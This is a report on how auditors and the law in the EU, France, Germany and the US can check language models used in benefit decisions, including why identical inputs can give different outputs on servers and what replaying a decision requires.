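# Auditing and Constraining Language Models in Government Decisions

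## How a language model enters a government decision, and what an auditor asks of it

Government agencies decide large numbers of individual cases, such as who gets a benefit, a permit or a visa. Some now use language models for parts of this work. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word. Agencies can use one to read a file, sort a case or draft the letter that explains the outcome. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Colorado's labor department has piloted AI tools for the officials who rule on unemployment insurance claims, and that New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information when someone files a claim.

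An auditor here means anyone who may later have to check such a decision, such as an appeal judge, an ombudsman, an inspector or a member of the agency's own quality staff. When an official has decided alone, the auditor reads the file, the rule and the stated reasons, and can question the official. A language model makes the job harder because it can produce different outputs from the same file on different occasions, and because the reasons in the letter may not be what produced the outcome.

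### An invented claim

Suppose a worker quits because her employer did not pay her for overtime, and then claims unemployment benefit. Her state requires that she earned at least $2,500 over a reference period of about a year and that she had "good cause" to quit. Her recorded earnings are $3,100.

The earnings test only requires checking that $3,100 is more than $2,500, so two people who start from the same wage record should get the same result. The $2,500 threshold is realistic. Colorado requires $2,500 or forty times the weekly benefit, whichever is greater, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2025). Agencies usually take the earnings from records that employers file, as the Niskanen Center's *How eligibility criteria for unemployment benefits can penalize lower earners* explains.

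"Good cause" is an open-textured legal term, meaning that applying it takes judgment. Every state disqualifies people who quit without it, but the U.S. Department of Labor notes that the definition varies by state. Under California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 500*, the state employment department's guide for claims interviewers, a worker has good cause if the employer repeatedly fails to pay wages when due or willfully refuses to pay them. One late payment is not enough. The facts must also clearly establish that the employer owed the money, even if the worker sincerely believes it did. The invented claim therefore depends on whether she worked the hours, whether the employer owed her for them, and how often it failed to pay. If her complaint is really about the hours themselves, it also matters whether she gave the employer a chance to adjust them.

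More numbers in the file do not necessarily help an adjudicator decide. Afane and colleagues describe a worker who quit within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, where the local rate for the job was $32 to $38. Colorado's guidance requires the cut to have been "unreasonable". The adjudicator has to consider whether it affected one person or everyone in the same class of job, how the economy and the employer were doing, and whether similar workers accepted it. An open-textured term can still include some fixed rules. California EDD treats a pay cut of 20% or more that comes with a transfer or demotion as good cause on its own. In most other wage-cut cases, the interviewer weighs all the circumstances.

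### How a language model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its vocabulary is the list of tokens it can produce. The text it works from is its context. In a benefits case, the context would include the claim file, the agency's instructions to the model, and perhaps extracts from the rules, most of which the claimant never sees.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Writing is then a loop:

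1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
3. The software picks one token.
4. That token joins the context, and the loop starts again.

The textbook's example is the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

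Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. If *u* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the token's probability is exp(*u*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, which favors the highest-scoring token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from .44 at a temperature of 1 to .59 at 0.5 and .95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely, and "all" has a probability of only .27. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead takes the most probable token every time.

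Suppose the model has read the invented claim and has written "The claimant left work". Suppose too that, at a temperature of 1, the next token has a .55 probability of being "with" (good cause) and a .45 probability of being "without". Over a hundred runs, a run being one execution of the model on one input, about 45 would go against her. That number falls to about 40 at a temperature of 0.5 and 12 at 0.1, and at zero she wins every time. The underlying scores haven't changed, so the case is as close as before, but the lower temperature hides this from anyone who sees a single output.

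The loop also explains why a small difference can grow. Once "without" is in the context, the model writes everything after it, including the reasons, as a continuation of a text in which she has lost. If the model writes the reasons first, the difference may enter earlier, for instance in whether the draft calls the missing overtime pay "repeated" or "disputed".

At a temperature of zero, a language model always picks the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this yields the same string every time if the context and the model are the same, but that developers of large models rarely do it because the text comes out generic and repetitive. On real servers, though, small numerical differences in the scores can change the output even at a temperature of zero.

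### The contrast with a conventional benefits program

Conventional benefits software applies rules that people have written as code. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such programs hand-coded systems and gives the state eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples. An auditor can find the line of code that compares earnings with a minimum and check that minimum against the statute.

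A language model has no such line. Its behavior comes from numerical weights, which an outside company has usually set by training the model on huge amounts of text. If the instructions mention the $2,500 minimum, the figure enters the context as tokens and shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow, but nothing in the loop itself forces the answer to comply with it.

Early legal expert systems, as Afane and colleagues describe them, represented a statute as a tree of yes-or-no facts and deferred when a required fact was missing. A language model, by contrast, always generates a next token, so it can say that the file is incomplete only if its training and instructions have made those words probable enough.

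The older expert systems are the obvious choice for the earnings test because they did well on fixed thresholds, but they failed on vague standards and uncertain facts. Experts had to encode statutes provision by provision, which took a great deal of work, and the resulting programs were brittle when the law changed. Much of the work in a claims office is finding out what happened. Claimants do not know which facts matter, employers send in conclusions without detail, and the two accounts conflict. Much of a language model's appeal to agencies is that it can at least produce a usable summary of a three-page letter about unpaid overtime, which a program that compares two numbers cannot do.

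Readable code also has limits. Rystrøm and colleagues note that thousands of interacting rules can be too many for anyone to hold in mind, and that some state platforms failed because programmers had coded the rules incorrectly. An auditor can trace such an error to its source, but the error still harms people until someone looks for it.

### Three roles in a case

What an auditor can inspect depends heavily on what the agency uses the model for. Earlier researchers sorted government AI by whether it suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgment. Rystrøm and colleagues object that these labels group very different technologies together, since a system that "suggests" might produce one risk score or several paragraphs of prose. This objection is weaker when every system is a language model. For language models, the useful distinction is whether they extract facts, recommend an outcome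 or make the decision.

**Extracting facts.** The model extracts defined facts from the file's free text, and an official or a coded program applies the rules to them. For the invented claim, the facts might be that the claimant earned $3,100, quit, and gave unpaid overtime as the reason. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) favors a looser version of this role, in which models extract a case's history and relevant information for the public-sector workers who handle it.

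This role leaves the most to inspect. The auditor can check each fact against the page it came from and then reapply the rule. If the model has turned $3,100 into $1,300, the coded rule will deny the claim even though the rule itself is correct, and checking the wage record will reveal the mistake. Omissions are harder to catch. If the file holds an email in which the employer promises to pay the overtime and the model leaves it out, the list of facts will look just as complete. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) proposes a log for automated welfare systems that would record which data went into the case record, which the system retrieved but excluded or gave less weight, and which it cut short. An auditor with that log could see whether the email reached the model, but not why the model left it out.

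A language model can also record a judgment as if it were a fact. An auditor can check "Claimant reports 30 unpaid hours" against the file, but "Employer owed wages: yes" decides half of the good-cause test, and a later coded rule will treat it as given.

**Recommending an outcome.** The model reads the file and the rules and drafts a result with reasons, which an official accepts, edits or rejects. The auditor can inspect the context, the draft, the final letter and every change between them, and can question the official. The auditor can't inspect the weighing that led to the draft, and often can't establish what the official thought either. If a draft went out unchanged, for example, the official may have scrutinized it for an hour or not at all.

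Using a language model can also change how the reasons for a decision are written. California EDD gives its staff standard paragraphs, such as one for a claimant who quit over reduced hours and has not shown undue hardship. Each paragraph states a defined ground, so an auditor can count how often it appears and test whether it fits the case. A model that writes new reasons for each letter can address details such as a particular worker's overtime, but it can also word the same ground differently each time, which makes the grounds harder to count and test.

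When a language model decides a case itself, its output becomes the decision and no official considers the case. An auditor can still examine the context, settings and output if the agency kept them, but the only people left to question are those who chose, configured or supplied the system. Rystrøm and colleagues stress that responsibility is then spread across the developer, the platform provider and the agency, each of which has partial control. Whatever role the model plays, the auditor can also decide the case afresh from the file to check whether the result was right. This is slow and does not show how the model reached its result.

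Agencies may describe a system as a recommender when in practice it decides. If officials approve every draft without reading it, the auditor should treat the system as one that decides.

### Four audit questions

An auditor who faces any of these systems has four things to find out.

1. **Can the agency repeat the decision?** The test is replay: running a past decision again from its records to see whether the same output returns. Differences in wording may be harmless. Instability, meaning different conclusions from the same model on repeated runs of the identical input, is not.
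2. **Are the stated reasons the real ones?** A faithful explanation names the factors that in fact produced the output. If the letter cites a lack of proof that the employer owed the overtime, the lack of proof should have made the difference, and not the worker's surname or clumsy English. Where the law obliges an agency to give reasons, this matters legally as well.
3. **Does the system treat like cases alike?** Another worker with the same earnings and the same quarrel over overtime should get the same result.
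4. **Did the decision stay within the law?** For the invented claim, that means the right minimum, a defensible reading of "good cause" and no forbidden considerations.

These are independent of one another, so none can stand in for the rest, not even repeatability, which is the easiest to measure. Each imaginary system below fails on exactly one of them, if "the law" means, for now, only the rules on who qualifies for benefit.

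| Imaginary system | Repeatable? | Real reasons? | Like cases alike? | Within the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles every claim properly, but the agency keeps no record of the model version or its instructions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches the right result each time, but cites a ground that played no part in it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Applies a stricter reading of "good cause" in one office than in another, both readings being permissible | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
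| Denies every claim, and gives as its reason that it denies every claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Real systems have come uncomfortably close to the absurd case in the last row. Afane and colleagues recount that in 2015 Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud without adequate evidence, and many had lost wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light. An auditor who reran such a system and got the same accusation would not learn whether the person had committed fraud. Conversely, a model that worded every letter differently but always reached the right conclusion on the right ground would fail a test that requires identical text, even though the variation would leave no claimant worse off.

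If a model is unstable on a single file, two workers with identical files can get different answers, so the model also fails to treat like cases alike. But a model that gives the same answer every time it is run on a given file can still give different answers to two files that differ only in a surname, which should make no difference.

People can also disagree about what counts as "alike". Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a coded rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months. The rule is easy to read, gives the same result for the same facts and is worded the same for everyone, yet it may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. An auditor cannot learn from the code whether a gap for maternity leave is the same as any other gap.

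For the earnings test in the invented claim, a coded comparison does well on all four questions with little effort, as long as the $3,100 figure and the $2,500 minimum are correct. Good cause can't be reduced to a comparison like this, so the auditor needs separate evidence for each question: repeated runs of the same file, a test of whether the stated reasons made a difference, pairs of files that differ only in what should not matter, and a reading of the case by someone who knows the law.

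## What the law requires a public body to show

The European and American rules described here mostly require a public body to have legal authority for automating a decision, to explain the decision, to let the person affected challenge it, and to keep officials in control. None of them requires a computer system to produce identical output on every run, but inconsistent output can still put an agency in breach. If a model grants a claim on one run and denies it on the next, the agency will struggle to explain the denial or to justify treating two claimants with the same facts differently.

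The rules differ by country, so it helps to imagine that the worker who quit over unpaid overtime has counterparts in France and Germany.

### When EU law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone unemployment benefit has legal effects, and the article applies to public bodies as well as companies. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorizes it and lays down safeguards. A benefits agency will normally need authorization by law, since claimants have no contract with it and cannot easily refuse consent.

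The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, first ruled on Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In that case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

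The CJEU disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, a firm could avoid Article 22 by saying its score was only preparation for someone else's decision. The customer would also have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the credit agency would have no duty to give one and the bank generally would not have the information.

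The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. Article 22 lists minimum safeguards only for automation based on contract or consent, but the court held that a national law authorizing automation must include them too. People must be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and challenge the result. The body responsible must use appropriate statistical methods, minimize errors and prevent discriminatory effects.

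Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership. Such decisions need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This restriction matters more for a language model than for conventional software. If the worker mentions in her letter that the long hours made her ill, a coded earnings test does not use that sentence, but a language model processes it along with the rest of the letter, and the agency cannot easily show that the illness did not influence the answer.

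Article 22 therefore mainly concerns whether a decision stayed within the law. Its safeguards against discrimination also concern whether the agency treats like cases alike. The article contains nothing about repeating a decision.

### What counts as an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person subject to an automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing too low. The credit firm behind the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information the firm gave her, including a score, contradicted the assessment by suggesting that her credit standing was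 very good.

The Vienna court's expert proposed that the firm disclose the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had given the customer on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also proposed that the firm provide a list of scores produced by the same calculation rule in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that the customer could check the disclosed information.

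The CJEU set a different standard, under which the person is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow it, and the operator must explain even a complex system. For a credit profile, a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

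For language models, the important word is "actually". The CJEU required the credit firm to explain how it had reached its real assessment, including why that assessment differed from the result it had disclosed. A plausible account of some other process would not be enough. This requirement closely matches the wording of the second audit question, which is whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

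An agency that used a language model on the overtime claim could tell the worker that the model received her statement, her employer's reply and the wage record, and that its instructions contained the good-cause test. It can take both facts from its records. If the agency also wants to tell her that proof of three missed payments would have changed the result, it has to test that claim, because it is a prediction about the model.

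Suppose, as before, that the model denies the original claim on 45 of every 100 runs, and that it denies a version with three proven missed payments on 30. If the agency runs each version once, a denial will turn into an approval about 32% of the time (0.45 × 0.70). But two runs of the unchanged original would produce the same switch about 25% of the time (0.45 × 0.55). The agency needs many runs, or a stable model, before it can reliably tell the worker what would have made the difference. Article 15 does not mention repeatability, but one kind of explanation the CJEU would accept depends on it.

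Suppliers may object that an explanation would expose trade secrets. The CJEU held that the body responsible must then give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests, and that the same applies to other people's data. A judge may therefore be able to compare a claimant's case with similar ones even if the claimant never sees them. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

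### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Articles 15 and 22 were still in force unchanged in late October 2026, although the European Commission had proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package consists of two laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The one on AI has taken effect, but the one on data had not reached negotiations between the EU institutions by October 2026. The member states' governments agreed their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

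The Commission's draft would change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the governments appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but negotiators could still restore it. If they did, agencies might be able to automate decisions more easily, and the CJEU's description of Article 22 as a prohibition in principle would have to be reconsidered.

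### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on AI systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk. These include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and helping authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Ordinary building permits are not on the list, so an agency could use the same model for benefits claims and building permits and have the high-risk duties only for the benefits claims.

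Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically while it operates. Agencies must retain the logs they control for at least six months. These logs help with rerunning a decision, but Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. It does not expressly require a benefits system to log the full context, the model version or the temperature, all of which are needed to rerun a decision. An appeal may also take longer than six months.

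Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The officials in charge must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. This lets them keep a decision within the law, but only trials can show whether they catch errors in practice.

Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when an agency bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly harms them. The agency must explain the model's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not use the word "solely", so it also covers decisions that an official makes with a model's help. Article 86 is less exact about the second audit question, since an agency could describe the model's role and the grounds for the decision without showing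 that those grounds influenced the model's output.

Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to requiring consistency. It requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects over its lifetime. A model could have the same accuracy every month and still give different answers on repeated runs of a close case, and an agency that measured only average accuracy would not detect this.

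The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on July 8, 2026, amended the Act to give agencies more time to prepare. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for migration and essential services, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028. The Commission had wanted to tie the dates to the availability of technical standards, but Rijo reports that Parliament insisted on fixed deadlines.

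The new date clearly covers Articles 12, 14 and 15, which set requirements for high-risk systems. A claimant and an agency could disagree about when the right in Article 86 begins, because that article depends on the same list of high-risk uses but is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies.

They could also disagree about which systems the Act covers. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts some systems on the list if they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment that someone else makes. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning they use personal data to evaluate things such as a person's work, health or economic situation. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records that the Commission has to issue guidelines on how to classify systems in practice. A model that summarizes claim files evaluates a claim to some extent if it writes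 "no evidence of unpaid wages", though an agency might describe its work as preparation. In SCHUFA, the CJEU refused to let the label "preparatory" settle a similar question under the GDPR.

### French and German limits on full automation

National law determines whether an agency may fully automate a decision. In decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets agencies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, subject to conditions. The agency must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain its main characteristics on request. If the person appeals to the agency, officials cannot rely solely on the algorithm again. The algorithm may not process sensitive data such as health.

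The Council added that the agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the agency can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to her. An agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

Whether this ban covers a language model is debatable. A typical model's weights stay fixed after training, so processing claims does not change them. On that view, the ban does not apply as long as the agency controls which version it uses. But if a supplier replaces the version without telling the agency, the system's behavior changes without the agency's approval, which is very close to what the Council prohibited. The duty to explain in detail is a greater obstacle. French administrative law also entitles people, on request, to learn the parameters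 of the processing and, where appropriate, the weight each had in their own case. A scoring formula has such weights, but none of a language model's billions of numerical weights is the weight given to a particular factor in a claim, such as an unpaid shift.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated decision only if legislation allows it and the case involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An agency has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do once the facts are established. It has a margin of assessment when courts accept its judgment within limits, as they do with examination grades. The rule would therefore bar an agency from letting a language model decide alone whether to waive a penalty when the law leaves that choice to the agency.

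It is less clear that section 35a protects every vague statutory term from full automation. German courts usually decide for themselves what such a term means, in which case the agency has no margin of assessment. Read literally, the section could allow full automation of a test that needs a great deal of judgment, provided that a statute authorized it. The German worker's claim would fall under a separate rule anyway, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which allows full automation of social benefit decisions if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. A dispute over whether she had an important reason to quit, the German equivalent of good cause, seems to be a reason for an official to handle hers. Both statutes also require an agency that automates decisions to consider relevant facts the person provides if the automated procedure would miss them.

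### Equal treatment and chance

The principle of equal treatment comes closest in European law to prohibiting instability. Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 3 of Germany's Basic Law guarantee equality before the law. Under this principle, an authority needs an objective justification for treating similar situations differently. If two German workers submit the same facts and the model grants only one claim, the agency cannot point to any difference between the claims, and the random choice of a token is hardly an objective justification.

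The principle covers conclusions, not wording. An agency may also change its practice for good reason, such as a court ruling. A change that occurs because a new model version applies "important reason" more strictly is different, because nobody at the agency decided to make it.

### The United States

The federal Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required an agency to examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. Under the older *Chenery* doctrine, a court judges the decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot later substitute a better explanation. Federal courts also expect an agency to treat similar cases similarly unless it has a legitimate reason not to.

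Under these doctrines, courts test whether the stated reasons are good enough, and only occasionally whether they are the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed the explanation was contrived. But under *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts normally do not probe how an official reached a decision. A letter with sound reasons could therefore survive review even if a language model wrote it and the official barely read it, unless something in the record gave the judge cause for suspicion.

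The worker in the American claim would deal with a state agency, which the federal act does not bind. State administrative law and the constitutional guarantee of due process apply instead. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have a hearing before the government cuts off their benefits, and that the decision-maker must state reasons and indicate the evidence behind them. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the required procedure depend on what is at stake for the person, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government.

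Because *Mathews* includes the risk of error, evidence that a model's decisions are unstable could matter in court. If a model denied the overtime claim on 45 of 100 runs, her lawyer could argue that a single run was too risky a basis for a denial. Courts have already considered the reliability of simpler tools. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho found that a formula for setting disabled people's Medicaid budgets was so unreliable that it violated due process. A year later, a federal court in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim because their jobs could depend on a secret algorithm's scores, which they had no meaningful way to verify. The Texas case is the closest of these to a demand for replay, but it concerned a statistical formula and employment rather than a language model and benefits.

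Federal agencies also follow guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Under its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An auditor could use the test results as evidence of how often outputs vary, but the memorandum does not limit that variation. It also does not apply to a state's unemployment office.

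Much of the American discussion concerns agencies' general rules rather than individual cases. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) advises agencies to run a model more than once on the same question, because variation can reveal uncertainty that a single answer hides, and treats agreement as a reason for more confidence. This is a reasonable way to catch close calls, but a model that has misread the legal test may give the same wrong answer every time. Ascher also advises against using a model where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work afresh. By that standard, an official could use a model to summarize a three-page letter, but perhaps not to confirm that a long medical file contains nothing relevant. Ascher offers both recommendations as good practice and does not suggest that courts could enforce them.

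### Does an official's signature make the decision human?

Lawyers disagree most about cases where a model recommends a result and an official signs it. If the decision is not "based solely on automated processing", Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and neither does the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, says the word "solely" has long been a concern.

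One position is that real human review is enough. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, first adopted in 2017, require the review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. On this view, an official who reads the case file, checks the model's draft against it and signs has made the decision, even if they change nothing.

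SCHUFA supports a broader position. The CJEU treated the score itself as the automated decision, without finding that the bank's refusal was fully automated, so a bank employee's later involvement made no difference. By the same reasoning, a draft marked "deny" could be an automated decision if officials almost always follow it. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems with credit agencies because organizations often use both to prepare decisions. On this reading, even fact extraction might count as an automated decision if the model records a judgment as a fact and a coded rule then denies the claim because of it.

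Part of the CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA applies even when a public agency runs its own model. The court wanted to stop automated processing with serious effects from escaping the safeguards in Article 22, and that can happen within a single agency. Those who prefer a narrower reading can fairly distinguish the case on the court's other concern, which was that a bank could not explain a score it had bought. SCHUFA involved a credit agency, a bank and a customer, whereas a public agency that runs its own model is responsible for both the draft and the decision, so the claimant knows whom to ask.

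The broader reading is hard to apply in practice. The CJEU did not say how strongly an official must rely on a draft, beyond noting that banks refused in almost all cases. If officials accept 98% of a model's drafts, they may be signing without reading, or the drafts may be good. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how long officials spend on each file, what they look at, and whether they catch deliberately planted mistakes.

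There is a similar disagreement about the duty to give reasons, which German law imposes on most written decisions. One view is that an official who properly checks a model's draft adopts its reasons, so the model has only saved time and nobody needs to know how it arrived at them. This is persuasive if the official has weighed the case. If the official signed without doing so, the decision contains reasons that no person held and that may not reflect how the model reached its result.

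The table shows whether each duty requires evidence on each of the four audit questions. "Indirectly" means the duty may be hard to meet without the evidence, even though the duty does not require it.

| Duty | Repeatable? | Real reasons? | Like cases alike? | Within the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | No | Indirectly, through the right to challenge | In part: prevent discriminatory effects | Yes: full automation needs a permitted basis |
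| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Indirectly, if the agency explains what would have changed the result | Yes: the procedure and principles "actually applied" | No | Indirectly: the person can challenge errors |
| AI Act Article 12 | In part: logs, with few fixed contents | No | No | Indirectly: logs help investigators |
| AI Act Article 14 | No | No | No | Yes: officials must be able to override the system |
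| AI Act Article 86 | No | In part: the model's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Indirectly: the person can challenge errors |
| French decision 2018-765 DC | In part: control over changes to the algorithm | Yes: how the agency applied the algorithm to the person | No | Yes: conditions on full automation |
| German section 35a | No | No | No | Yes: no full automation where there is discretion or a margin of assessment |
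| European equal treatment | Indirectly: conclusions cannot vary by chance | No | Yes | Yes |
| US Administrative Procedure Act | No | In part: courts rarely look behind the stated reasons | Yes, unless the agency justifies the difference | Yes |
| US due process | Indirectly, through the risk of error | In part: reasons and evidence | No | Yes: a fair procedure |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Indirectly, through testing | No | In part: monitoring for adverse impacts | In part: human oversight and appeals |

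## Engineering analysis: why identical inputs give different outputs, and what replay takes

Even at a temperature of zero, most servers do not produce repeatable output. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight kinds of task, with settings that should have made the output identical. No model was consistent, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

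Identical inputs give different outputs because of sampling, rounding, the way servers group requests, and changes in the model or equipment. To replay a decision, an auditor needs each of these to be controlled or recorded.

### Deliberate sampling

At temperatures above zero, the software chooses each token using random numbers. It generates them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same random numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most modern serving software uses. The software draws a random number for each token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds the result to that token's score, and picks the token with the highest total.

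An agency can make this step repeatable by recording the seed, but that does not help if the scores change from run to run.

### Rounding and near ties

A computer running a language model rounds the results of its calculations, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains this with a format that keeps only three significant digits. In such a format, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,230, because 1,234 rounds down, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds up to 1,240. The company also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

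These differences are usually tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly the same score. Many models calculate in BF16, a compact number format in which neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) records a case where a score changed by that amount, from 24.625 to 24.5, at step 280 of an output. This reversed the order of two competing tokens and changed the text.

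Suppose the claim of the worker who quit over unpaid overtime is slightly closer than before. After "The claimant left work", the token "with" (good cause) scores 24.625 and "without" scores 24.5. If these are the only candidates, their probabilities are about .53 and .47, and at a temperature of zero she wins. If rounding lowers the first score by one step, the two scores are equal. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, breaks such a tie by taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, so she could lose because "without" is listed before "with".

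*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a near tie. In one answer to a question, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A single step of 0.125 is enough to explain the change, since it multiplies the ratio between two probabilities by about 1.13, which is also roughly the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91.

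### Batch size and server load

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times, it gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines found that a common explanation for varying outputs, that a GPU adds up results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for language models.

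The order of addition changes mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. GPU calculation routines, called kernels, divide up their work differently depending on batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone, the routine splits the sum between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four requests, both units are already busy, so one of them adds a + b + c + d from left to right. The two orders can give slightly different totals for the same request.

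Batch size depends on how busy the server is. A claim might run alone at 3 a.m. and share a batch with dozens of other requests at 10 a.m. The model does not use those other requests to process the claim, but their number affects the rounding. To reproduce the output on an ordinary server, an auditor would have to recreate the traffic at the moment of the decision.

The batch can affect "mixture-of-experts" models more directly. Karvonen and colleagues note that these models send each token to only some of their sub-networks, and that capacity limits can make this choice depend on the other requests in the batch. Servers also save time by splitting up long prompts and reusing stored calculations from earlier requests. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) showed that both practices can change the scores.

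Outputs can also vary without batching. Qi and colleagues found that one default routine on an Nvidia H100 GPU produced different outputs when they repeated a single request with nothing else in the batch. The variation stopped when they switched that routine off.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often the batch changes a token at a temperature of zero. In five models it did so at 0.3–1.3% of steps, counting only steps where the two outputs had been identical up to that point. For one Llama model working on math problems, the rate was 0.48%. If every token carried that risk independently, about three quarters of 300-token letters would contain at least one change.

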